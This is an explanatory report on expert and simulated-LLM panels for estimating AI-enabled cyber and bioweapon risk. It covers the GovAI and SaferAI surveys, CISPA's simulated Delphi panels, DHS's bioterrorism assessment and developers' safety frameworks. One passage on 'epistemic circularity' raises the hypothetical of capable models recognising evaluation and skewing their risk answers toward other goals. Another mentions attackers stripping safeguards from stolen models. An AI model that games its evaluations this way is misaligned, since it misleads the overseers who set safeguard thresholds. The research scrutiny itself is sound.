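This condition describes what people achieve with AI, so respondents did not have to guess how solving a puzzle relates to success in practice. The organisers had also tested the wording twice on a small group and revised it when people misunderstood. SaferAI's pilot suggests that such testing is well worth doing.

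For the detailed estimate, Halstead and Righetti divided attackers into five classes. For each class *i*, they multiplied the chance that its members could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to, which gives *p*ᵢ. Then

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₅)

With only two classes, at 20 and 10 percent, the chance that at least one attacks would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent. Adding the two figures would count twice the cases in which both attack. The formula treats the classes as independent, but a new defence could stop several of them at once.

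Multiplying by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage. The respondents estimated capability and willingness, but the damage range of $1 billion to $150 billion came from the paper itself. In this model, AI that met the condition would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major attack.

The direct questions gave these medians for 2026:

| | Chance of a $10 billion attack if AI meets the condition | Increase over baseline | Expected total damage, baseline | Expected total damage if AI meets the condition |
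|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 41% | 3.5 times | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3 times | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti summarise the rise in expected damage as two- to fivefold. The experts and superforecasters agreed fairly well about the size of the increase, even though the experts thought a $10 billion attack was almost three times as likely as the superforecasters did.

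The dollar figures are much less consistent. Halstead and Righetti used the respondents' baseline chances of a $10 billion attack to calculate expected damage of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. Yet the experts themselves estimated total expected damage at $15 billion, and the superforecasters at $10 billion. The totals include smaller and repeated attacks, but Halstead and Righetti do not think these could explain the gap. They consider the totals implausible because the damage from the two worms of 2017, averaged over the years since 2009, is only about $1 billion a year.

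The format of the question probably explains much of the gap. To get the totals, the organisers asked for the probability of damage in each of several ranges, the highest from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The median expert gave that range a probability of 0.095 percent, which adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion a year to expected damage, as much as or more than the whole historical average. Few people can tell a probability of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but here the difference changes the estimate by billions of dollars. Direct questions can therefore be as sensitive to the organisers' choices as a detailed model.

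The experts may still have been closer to the truth than the historical average, because two past attacks are too few to rule out a higher average. Halstead and Righetti themselves think that modest changes to the 2017 worms could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. If an attack of that size had a 5 percent chance of happening each year, it would add $5 billion to expected annual damage, yet there would be a 42 percent chance that none happened in 17 years.

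The detailed model also showed that the authors, the experts and the superforecasters disagreed substantially about which attackers would cause the damage, even though their estimates of total damage were similar. They differed most over how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level groups are. Someone choosing safeguards needs to know this, because measures that stop a lone hacker may not stop a state.

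### Disagreement over policy

The survey also asked how two alternatives to open release would change the risk. In the first, companies would keep their models private, train them to refuse dangerous requests and guard against attempts to bypass the refusals. In the second, vetted defenders would get the unrestricted model four months before its open release.

The median respondent in each group thought that either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed strongly about how much. Many expected refusals to stop mainly the less skilled attackers. They worried that sophisticated groups would steal a model, strip out its safeguards and sell access to its capabilities. Several doubted that defenders with early access could fix enough flaws in four months, and some argued that the eventual open release would undo much of the benefit.

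Part of the difficulty is that attackers and defenders can use the same ability. Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise for two weeks to three months after a more capable model is released, because many users are slow to install fixes. After that, the model could raise or lower the risk, since software companies can use AI to remove flaws before they sell a product. The survey gives developers a reason to test for this ability, as Halstead and Righetti recommend, but little help in choosing a release policy.

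### Estimates that models overtake

SaferAI designed its panels to be useful for future models. Once experts have linked five levels of a benchmark to risk, anyone can use a new model's score to estimate risk without consulting the experts again. But after a model solves every task, the estimate stays the same however much better models become.

The best scores SaferAI used in its October 2025 simulations were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. Models have since become much better at this kind of work. Halstead and Righetti report that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws.

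GovAI's respondents had not expected such fast progress. The median expert thought AI would meet the survey's condition in 2031 or 2032 (the report gives both dates), and the median superforecaster expected it about two years earlier. Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative and find it hard to rule out that a model like Mythos, if released openly and without safeguards, would already meet the condition. The biology panel had also underestimated the speed of progress on the virology test.

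But the condition concerns what moderately skilled people can do, and the exploits from Mythos came from expert teams with very large computing budgets. Only a trial with moderately skilled hackers could show whether a model meets the condition.

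## Can AI models stand in for an expert panel?

SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios together need thousands of estimates, so the team used a human panel for only one and had a language model play the experts for the other eight. Murray and colleagues argue that simulated experts would be useful even if they only matched human forecasters, because they are much faster and cheaper.

In *Scalable Delphi*, researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, reran SaferAI's nine-person panel with simulated experts. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the run took 11 minutes and cost $10.94, instead of several weeks and thousands of dollars. The quality of the answers is much harder to establish than the savings, because nobody can observe most of the quantities involved.

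### How a simulated panel works

The CISPA researchers instruct one model to answer as five people, including a specialist in defending networks, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated experts follow the Delphi method and give written reasons for their estimates. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and summarises the answers between rounds. The panel's estimate is the average of the final answers.

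The researchers cannot compare these estimates with the truth, so they look for signs of unreliability. They check whether the panel can predict known results, whether its estimates change in response to evidence, and whether its estimates agree with those of human experts.

### Predicting known test scores

For the first check, the researchers used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores for 10 to 16 AI agents each. They hid one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. In the February 2026 version of the study, the correlation between estimated and true scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

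The models' estimates were close to the true scores as well as highly correlated with them, with average errors of 4.5 to 4.9 percentage points on Cybench. A high correlation alone wouldn't show this, since a panel that always answered half the true value would also have a correlation of 1. The models weren't simply remembering published results, because their errors were about three to four times as large when the researchers asked for the Cybench scores without supplying any other scores.

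This shows that the models can estimate a missing value in a table of similar numbers. One simulated expert, for example, estimated GPT-4o's score at around 30 percent because it judged the model weaker than one that had scored 38 percent and stronger than one that had scored 22.5 percent. No such table exists for a simulated panel to use when asked how many more criminal groups would attack small companies, so success in predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence of how well it would answer that question.

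### Responding to evidence

A panel's estimates are useful only if they respond to the evidence it receives, so the researchers repeated the prediction task without the names and descriptions of the agents, the benchmark, or both. On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative with only anonymous numbers and above 0.85 with full information. On BountyBench, it rose only from about 0.82 to above 0.92, because the table of scores was informative by itself.

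The Cybench improvement looks larger than it is because of how the test hides scores. Hiding the best agent's score lowers the average of the others, and hiding the worst agent's score raises it. If a panel has no other information and always guesses that average, its guesses will be lower when the hidden score is higher, and the correlation between the two will be exactly −1. Cooke complained of a similar distortion when critics tested his weights by leaving out one question at a time.

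The check shows that the panel uses the information it is given. But for an unobservable quantity, nobody knows how much a piece of evidence should change the estimate. The researchers faced this problem when they had GPT-5.1 redo a human panel's forecasts of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. After they added measurements made since the original study, the model's median forecasts fell by about 20 percent, but they don't claim that this was the right amount.

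### Agreeing with human experts

The researchers also gave their panels the questions from SaferAI's pilot, in which two small groups of experts had estimated criminals' chance of success at one stage of an attack. The two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the more worried group's by only 5.0 points.

GPT-5.1's 5.0-point difference from one group is less impressive than it sounds, because the model must have been at least 11.6 points from the other group, and nobody knows which group was right. The groups were also tiny. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, gave higher estimates than either group and differed from the more worried one by 12.8 points.

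The choice of model affected the estimates more than the choice of personas. Replacing the five specialist personas with five identical superforecasters changed the average estimates by two or three points, while the two models differed by at least 7.8 points.

For quantities with no upper limit, the gap between models was enormous. A later version of the study compares simulated panels with SaferAI's nine experts on extortion attacks against small companies. These are the median final estimates for AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task:

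| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives roughly 12,000 attempts a year for the humans, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Opus. An organiser who used only Opus would have forecast about 19 times as many attempts as one who used only GPT-5.1.

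The written reasons don't explain the difference. Both models listed much the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but GPT-5.1 multiplied the number of attackers by about 2.7 and Opus by about 18. When the researchers sorted 1,862 human and simulated reasons by the kinds of argument they contained, the categories explained less than 2 percent of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the question already explained. This weakens one of the main arguments for simulated panels, which is that anyone can audit their reasoning.

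### SaferAI's comparison

Murray and colleagues compared the same nine experts with five personas played by another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a single round because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their quantity estimates were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70 percent.

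The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but this is only mildly encouraging because everyone started from the same baseline. Suppose attackers pass a stage 70 percent of the time without AI, and human experts estimate that they would pass 75 percent of the time with it. A simulated expert that repeated the baseline would be only 7 percent below the human estimate, despite missing the whole effect of AI. A fair test would compare the simulated experts with a rule that always predicts no change.

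The errors on quantities matter more because they compound when the risk model multiplies the factors. In SaferAI's results, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues warn that the totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

An analyst can't simply scale the simulated estimates up, though. Sonnet 4.5 estimated lower quantities than the human panel did, while Opus 4.1, from the same company, estimated a much higher number of attacks. The two teams used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference. If so, the estimates depend on the prompt as well as the model.

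The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, which is inconsistent because they had been told that such an AI could solve all the easier tasks too. They may have reacted to how relevant each task seemed to the attack. The human experts' totals rose steadily, but these experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give a higher number for each harder task.

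In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by highly capable states and extortion of large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks less harmful than no AI at all. Their written reasons suggested that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from the width of their ranges. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose mean is

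mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 5 to 60, which gives a mean of 17.5. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a range of only 8 to 15, the mean drops to about 11.2. The model's output then shows a large improvement, even though the expert thinks AI makes things slightly worse.

Human experts became more uncertain about the total risk, and gave more weight to extreme outcomes, as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The simulated experts showed no such pattern. For a regulator worried about rare disasters, this may be a more serious fault than a low average estimate.

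### False agreement

SaferAI's simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Agreement between independent experts is evidence that they are right, but five personas of one model learned from the same data and will tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* estimators are equally good and every pair of them has errors with correlation *r*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

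independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.9, five are worth about 1.1, and so are a hundred. Nobody has measured the true correlation for risk estimates, since that would require knowing the answers. Human experts share textbooks and news reports too, but they have at least had different careers.

Using models from several companies helps only if their errors differ. On one of SaferAI's questions, models from two companies made the same error. The question asked for the average ransom, and the worksheet stated that 30 percent of victims paid and that those who did paid $550,000 on average. The organisers wanted the average among those who paid, and the human panel answered accordingly. In both the GPT-5.1 and the Opus panel, four out of five simulated experts started from about $165,000, the average across all victims (30 percent of $550,000). The wording made this a reasonable reading,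 but anyone who saw eight of the ten simulated experts agree would have been too confident in it.

The second round made the results worse. Only one Opus persona had read the question as intended, and it first answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, the persona cut its answer to $275,000, explaining that its estimate had been an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had read the question differently. Across all the questions, about half of the simulated experts' written reasons cited the panel's average or feedback, compared with 0.6 percent of the humans' reasons. Only second-round reasons could cite these, so nearly all second-round reasons must have done so.

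After the researchers clarified the wording, every simulated expert's initial estimate was within 6 percent of $550,000. This suggests that simulated panels have a modest but practical use as a cheap way to find ambiguous questions before human experts see them.

Shared training data may be a particular problem for unprecedented harms such as AI-assisted catastrophes, which are not well represented in it. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which language models' estimates were biased towards well-represented situations.

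### Weighting models by their scores

An organiser who cannot assume that all the models are equally good could test them on seed questions, as Cooke does with people. Zheng and Zhang (2026) tried this in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, using multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as biology and economics. The models gave a probability for every possible answer to each question, but did not estimate any risks. A fifth of the questions served as seeds, and the rest tested the combined answers.

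The weights are gentler than those of the Classical Model, which often gives most experts nothing. In each subject, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct seed answers. If one model's mean is 0.8 and another's is 0.4, the first gets two thirds of the weight. On the harder of the two exams, the shares of correct answers were:

| Panel | Best single model | Equal weights | Cooke-style weights |
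|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 87.8% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Seven models of mixed quality | 88.0% | 83.8% | 87.8% |

Weighting helped most when the panel included weaker models, but even then it only brought the panel back to about the level of its best member. It was more useful against deliberate sabotage. Zheng and Zhang took a panel of three real models and added five artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy in that subject was 67 percent with equal weights and 89 percent with Cooke-style weights.

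Unlike people, models can answer hundreds of seed questions without tiring, so the tests used to weight them don't have to be short. But Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that the weights may not carry over if the seed questions differ from the real ones, and exam questions differ greatly from estimates of how many criminals will use AI. Weighting also can't correct a mistake that every model makes, because it only shifts influence from one model to another.

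### Models that help to judge models

If simulated experts supply the link between test scores and harm, and a regulator uses that link to set a capability threshold, AI models have helped decide which AI models need further safeguards. Jackson and colleagues call this epistemic circularity. If a model makes the ordinary error of underestimating how much AI can help attackers, the threshold will be too lax, and later models that need further safeguards will fall below it.

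Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable models may recognise when they are being evaluated and give answers that serve other goals. They cite no case of this in risk estimation. A developer could also influence the estimates, deliberately or not, through how it trains a model. Using models from competing developers would make both problems easier to notice, but it would not remove errors the models share.

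As a safeguard, SaferAI had one cybersecurity expert check all the simulated estimates for implausible values. This should catch absurd numbers, but it is less likely to catch a plausible estimate that is 70 percent too low, especially since a reviewer who sees a finished estimate may anchor on it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this anchoring risk in their experts' reviews of the baseline figures.

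Even an accurate simulated panel might not persuade policymakers. Jackson and colleagues expect them to trust human experts more, and favour combining the two. The CISPA researchers likewise suggest that people estimate the most important quantities in a risk model and leave the rest to AI. That division is sensible, but in SaferAI's models the important quantities include the number of attackers and the damage they do, so human panels would still have to make the hardest estimates.

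## Government experience with nuclear safety and bioterrorism panels

US government agencies consulted expert panels about rare disasters long before anyone did so for AI. Nuclear regulators developed a method for studying reactor accidents. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later applied it to bioterrorism, and that use drew serious objections.

### Reactor accidents

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, multiply the probability of each by its consequences, and add up the results. Risk modellers now do much the same for routes to AI misuse.

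Structured expert elicitation in nuclear safety builds on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Rasmussen Report of 1975. In 1991 the commission published case studies that used formally elicited expert judgments where experiments and computer models could not settle a question. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a survey of elicitation manuals, lists nuclear agency guidance from 1996 and 1997.

Severe reactor accidents are rare, but the failures that lead to them, such as a stuck valve, are common enough to count. Reactor experts can also reason from physics and engineering. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics on which some experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. The behavior of hot steel clearly belongs in the first group, but people's decisions may well belong in the second, as Colson and Cooke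 also warned.

Reactors also don't adapt to being studied or strengthened, as a terrorist might.

### The Homeland Security assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, which completed the first assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk.

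Battelle took its method from nuclear safety. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, Battelle called the translation from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward". The analysts drew an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step to show what might happen next. It had 17 steps, including decisions by attackers and responses by defenders. Every branch needed a probability, and the full model used more than 3,000 probability distributions.

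*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) reports that dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities. Most of them came from Battelle itself, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. A group of experts agreed on an expected probability for each branch, reportedly with some guidance on its range, such as a 5th and a 95th percentile. The procedure sought consensus and drew heavily on colleagues from one organisation, two weaknesses that the IDEA protocol tries to avoid.

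The experts also had trouble giving the chain of conditional probabilities that Battelle had planned to ask for, such as the chance that attackers would choose option B if they had not chosen option A. Battelle instead let the experts divide the probability among all the options at once, then converted their answers into conditional probabilities itself.

For the 2008 assessment, Battelle designed a tool that lets an expert compare options instead of stating probabilities directly. Suppose the expert thinks one of four options is the most likely, and the others are 25, 50 and 75 percent less likely than that one. The relative weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 2.5, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The expert then adjusts the spread around these figures until it looks right. This change is sensible because most people find it easier to say that one thing is half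 as likely as another than to state either probability.

### The National Research Council's review

DHS asked the National Research Council to review the assessment. An interim report in 2007 called the method "adequate but incomplete". The final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was much harsher, citing mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated models and more detail than the data could support. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected these faults.

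One mistake concerned repeated attacks. If attackers have a probability *λ* of getting away with each further attempt, the expected number of successful attacks, counting the first, is 1/(1 − *λ*). When *λ* is 0.9, that is 10. The formula in the DHS report gave 1.25, and a replacement that Battelle offered after the committee complained gave 91. Better expert judgments could not have made up for this error, because it was in the arithmetic applied to them.

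The committee also thought DHS had asked the experts for too much. If *ξ*₁, *ξ*₂ and so on are the uncertain probabilities of the outcomes at one step, and *f*₁(*x*), *f*₂(*x*) and so on are the distributions of harm that follow from each outcome, then the overall distribution of harm is

*f*(*x*) = E(*ξ*₁) *f*₁(*x*) + E(*ξ*₂) *f*₂(*x*) + …

where E means the expected value. Only the expected probabilities appear in the formula, so the experts' ranges around them have no effect on the result. The committee concluded that DHS should ask for single probabilities.

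Replacing a panel's range with its expected value is right for one step, but it can give the wrong answer over several. Suppose an expert panel thinks the chance of passing each of two steps is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and that both chances are high or low together. The chance of passing both steps is then 0.04 or 0.64, which averages 0.34, but multiplying the two expected values gives only 0.25. Estimates of AI misuse are likely to have linked errors like these. Dropping the ranges would also hide how unsure the panel was.

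The committee also objected that DHS had rescaled its results so that the risks of all the agents added up to one. If better detection and response cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the committee pointed out, none of the published numbers would change. DHS (2008) replied that its leaders and the White House had wanted relative risks, and that the scaling was easy to remove. Relative risks can show which threat to work on first, but not where to set a capability threshold.

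### Adversaries who adapt

The most important objection was that the assessment treated attackers' decisions as chance events. Its experts estimated the probability that attackers would choose each option, much as they might estimate the probability of a valve sticking.

An accurate estimate of how people behave can become wrong once someone acts on it. Suppose football penalty takers shoot to the left 70 percent of the time, and a goalkeeper who dives to the correct side saves 40 percent of shots. An analyst who treats the 70 percent as fixed will advise the goalkeeper always to dive left, and will predict that this saves 28 percent of penalties. Once the takers notice, they will all shoot right and the goalkeeper will save none.

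The committee noted that if new research showed one kind of attack to be far more harmful than anyone had thought, the probability that attackers would choose it would stay the same in the DHS model. The committee wanted the analysis to produce the probabilities of attackers' decisions instead of taking them from experts at the start.

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* offers several methods, the simplest of which is red teaming, where people play the attackers and try to win. Red teaming is fairly cheap and reveals what defenders have overlooked, but it doesn't directly show how to divide a budget among different defences.

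A decision tree keeps most of the event tree. Wherever the attackers make a choice, the analyst replaces the experts' probabilities with the assumption that the attackers pick the option with the highest expected damage. Experts still estimate the steps that really are uncertain, such as whether something works.

A third approach models both sides. The defender chooses a set of investments *d*, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack *a*, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever response *m* the investments allow. The best investments are those that give

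min over *d* of { max over *a* of [ damage(*d*, *a*) − max over *m* of mitigation(*d*, *a*, *m*) ] }

The defender looks for the investments that leave the worst remaining attack as mild as possible. A budget holder can use this to decide what to fund without guessing at attackers' intentions. The committee also proposed a game-theory model, in which each side's choices depend on the other's, but said the model could not yet compare whole portfolios of defences.

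Parnell and colleagues, who sat on the committee, also made the weaker argument that multiplying many small probabilities makes any particular attack look negligible. But a long, detailed sequence of events usually is improbable, and a risk assessment allows for this by adding up all the sequences. Multiplying the probabilities is not itself a mistake, though the result will be wrong if the list of sequences is incomplete or the probabilities are too low.

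### The defence of fixed probabilities

DHS replied that its experts had already taken the adversary's intelligence into account. It said intelligence analysts had discussed the attackers' aims and likely reasoning before giving their probabilities, and had considered what consequences the attackers might expect. According to DHS, one member of the committee had agreed at a 2007 meeting that analysts could do this.

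DHS also criticized the alternatives. A model in which attackers always choose the most damaging option assumes that they know which option that is. The US government could not always predict the consequences of an attack, even after years of work on its own models, and DHS doubted that terrorists could do better. A realistic model would need data on what attackers believe would happen, and even fewer data exist on that. The committee had accepted that its approach would give a conservative estimate.

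Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a university centre on the economics of terrorism, wrote a defence of the method at the department's request. They argued that every probability is conditional, so experts can estimate what attackers will do given today's defences and estimate again when the defences change. Of seven leading risk analysts they polled, five agreed that the method was useful for assessing terrorism risk, and the other two had reservations about using it alone. The seven did not necessarily know the DHS assessment, so the poll is evidence about the general method but provides little evidence about how well Battelle had applied it.

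The conditional argument justifies using a panel to describe the risk under present defences, but not using the same answers to estimate how much a new defence would help, because attackers may change their choices once it is in place. The panel has to answer again for each defence under consideration. The Forecasting Research Institute did something like this in its 2025 biology survey when it asked for a second risk estimate with safeguards in place. Even then, each expert needed to imagine how attackers would respond, and readers cannot tell from a single number whether an expert did so.

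Both sides had a point, but they were mostly answering different questions. A panel can judge what attackers seem likely to do now, while an attacker-defender model can estimate how bad the outcome could be if attackers choose well. A decision-maker can be fairly comfortable if the two answers are close, but if they are far apart, current safety depends on the attackers' ignorance, which AI might reduce.

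### What changed afterwards

DHS said that it had already adopted several of the recommendations in its 2008 assessment and planned to start studying other models in the 2009 budget year. Battelle also intended to consult a much wider group of experts. DHS publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates. It kept a form of relative risk, which one of the committee's members had helped improve. It admitted only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said that this error had not affected the results.

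Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in the 2008 assessment would alter the committee's verdict. The argument over method was not settled. *Outthinking the Terrorists*, a later book chapter, still reviews both direct elicitation from intelligence experts and models of adaptive opponents, along with a third approach, computer analysis of intelligence reports.

DHS also ran a much simpler scoring exercise alongside the event tree, and its results matched 75 to 80 percent of the tree's priorities. This gives some support to the ranking, but it also raises doubt about how much the thousands of extra probabilities in the tree had added.

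### Surveys of the threat

In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar surveyed other experts on broader questions about weapons of mass destruction. They put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29 percent, according to a newspaper report cited by Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory. No attack came, but that is only weak evidence against the forecast. The bigger problem is that the figure looks like a measurement but doesn't show how much the experts disagreed or how little evidence they had.

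In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) addressed the same kind of question because officials were weighing the risks of some legitimate biological research. They argue that judging the security risk of such research requires first estimating how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how open the research is to misuse. They call this kind of assessment "fraught with uncertainty".

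*Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017), a later Delphi study by some of the same researchers, covered government research into biological threats. It found a need for more discussion of the "red line" that such research should never cross and of the point at which scientists know enough about a topic to stop. AI developers face a similar difficulty with capability thresholds, because experts can agree that a threshold is needed well before they agree on where to set it.

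### Asking for more than a probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability does not distinguish randomness from ignorance. He thinks probability often works well for cyber intrusions, which are common enough to yield statistics. For AI catastrophes, ignorance dominates, and he recommends two other measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics.

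He explains them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. You know that one side has a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. You know that two sides have no star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

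An expert's view then consists of three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. From them,

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

An expert who says 25 percent might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], a well-understood risk that will probably not happen, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost total ignorance. A policymaker should make a decision about safeguards in both cases, but should also seek more research in the second.

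Lohn applies this to a study in which one group of forecasters put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another put it at 25 percent. Both groups could have had the same Belief. If the sceptics' numbers were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would agree on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only on the evidence against it. The organisers did not ask, so nobody knows whether the groups shared the same Belief. Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that they did not.

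Lohn's formula for probability assumes that the unknown sides of the die have stars in the same proportion as the known ones. Someone who gave each unknown side an even chance of having a star would get 5/12 instead of 1/3. For the nearly ignorant expert above, the same change raises the probability from 25 percent to about 50 percent. When an expert knows that little, the probability mostly reflects the analyst's assumption about what is unknown. This supports Lohn's complaint about single numbers, but it also means that his three numbers cannot be recovered from one.

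### Gains and losses

Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports a danger, and using it protects decision-makers against alarm based on speculation. But for an unprecedented harm, Belief will be close to zero whether or not the harm is coming, so a government that waited for high Belief would act late.

Plausibility has the opposite fault, because it is close to one for every poorly understood danger and so can't help to rank them. It does suit someone who wants to avoid the worst, since it is high for anything that the evidence has not ruled out. Lohn expects that some plausibility figures will be alarmingly large and may lead to more aggressive policy.

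Combining several experts' judgments is harder still. Lohn takes two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe and tries different assumptions about the rest of their views. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the experts' numbers together. They differ in how they treat conflict, the share of the total in which one expert is certain the catastrophe will happen and the other is certain it won't. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling is closer to an average.

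| The rest of each expert's view | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty against, but the analyst trusts each expert only 30 percent | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

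The results diverge much further with a full panel. If ten experts are each 20 percent certain of a catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 89 percent. If they are each 20 percent certain of it and 80 percent certain against, the same rule gives about one in a million. Both results follow from treating every expert as an independent source of evidence. Experts on AI risk read much the same papers and test results, so the rule is wrong for most panels. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when experts have seen the same evidence, and he acknowledges that the large differences between the rules' results are an important shortcoming.

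A decision-maker also loses the ability to check the experts. Seed questions can expose bad probabilities and ranges, but an expert who always claims complete ignorance gives a Belief of zero and a Plausibility of one, which no event can prove wrong. Lohn accepts that experts have had less practice with these measures and may be less accurate, but says he proposes them mainly to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk.

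For that purpose, he suggests keeping the question about probability and also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. An organiser could easily add these two questions to an existing panel without adopting any of the combination rules, and publish each expert's answers next to the probabilities.

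## What AI developers, test builders and regulators disclose

Publishing each expert's answers, as Lohn suggests, would be a big change for AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish safety frameworks, documents that set capability thresholds and explain what the company will do when a model reaches one. All four say they consult experts, but they give far less detail than the Forecasting Research Institute or SaferAI gave about their panels. A company may run careful panels in private, but outsiders can't check that work.

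### Anthropic

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and to deploy them. It reaches the second if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

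The second threshold is unusually specific. In footnotes, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, puts the number of such specialists in the hundreds, and compares the team's prospects with what they would be if only the AI models of 2023 were available. The experts in SaferAI's pilot kept asking for this kind of detail. The first threshold is much less detailed, and two experts could easily disagree about how much help counts as significant.

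Anthropic does not say who helped write these definitions, but it describes how it produces the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. Its own experts assess the risks and write a draft, colleagues criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy contains no rule for combining the experts' views. Internal criticism goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, but Anthropic does not promise to publish it.

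Outside reviewers' disagreements are more likely to become public. When Anthropic commissions a full external review, it asks the reviewers to publish their objections to the report's main claims, with reasons. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. But its policy requires such a review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research. Heavy redaction of a biological risk analysis would not trigger a review by itself, though the Trust can ask for one at any time.

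The policy's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic sorts cyber risks into tiers in a separate compliance document.

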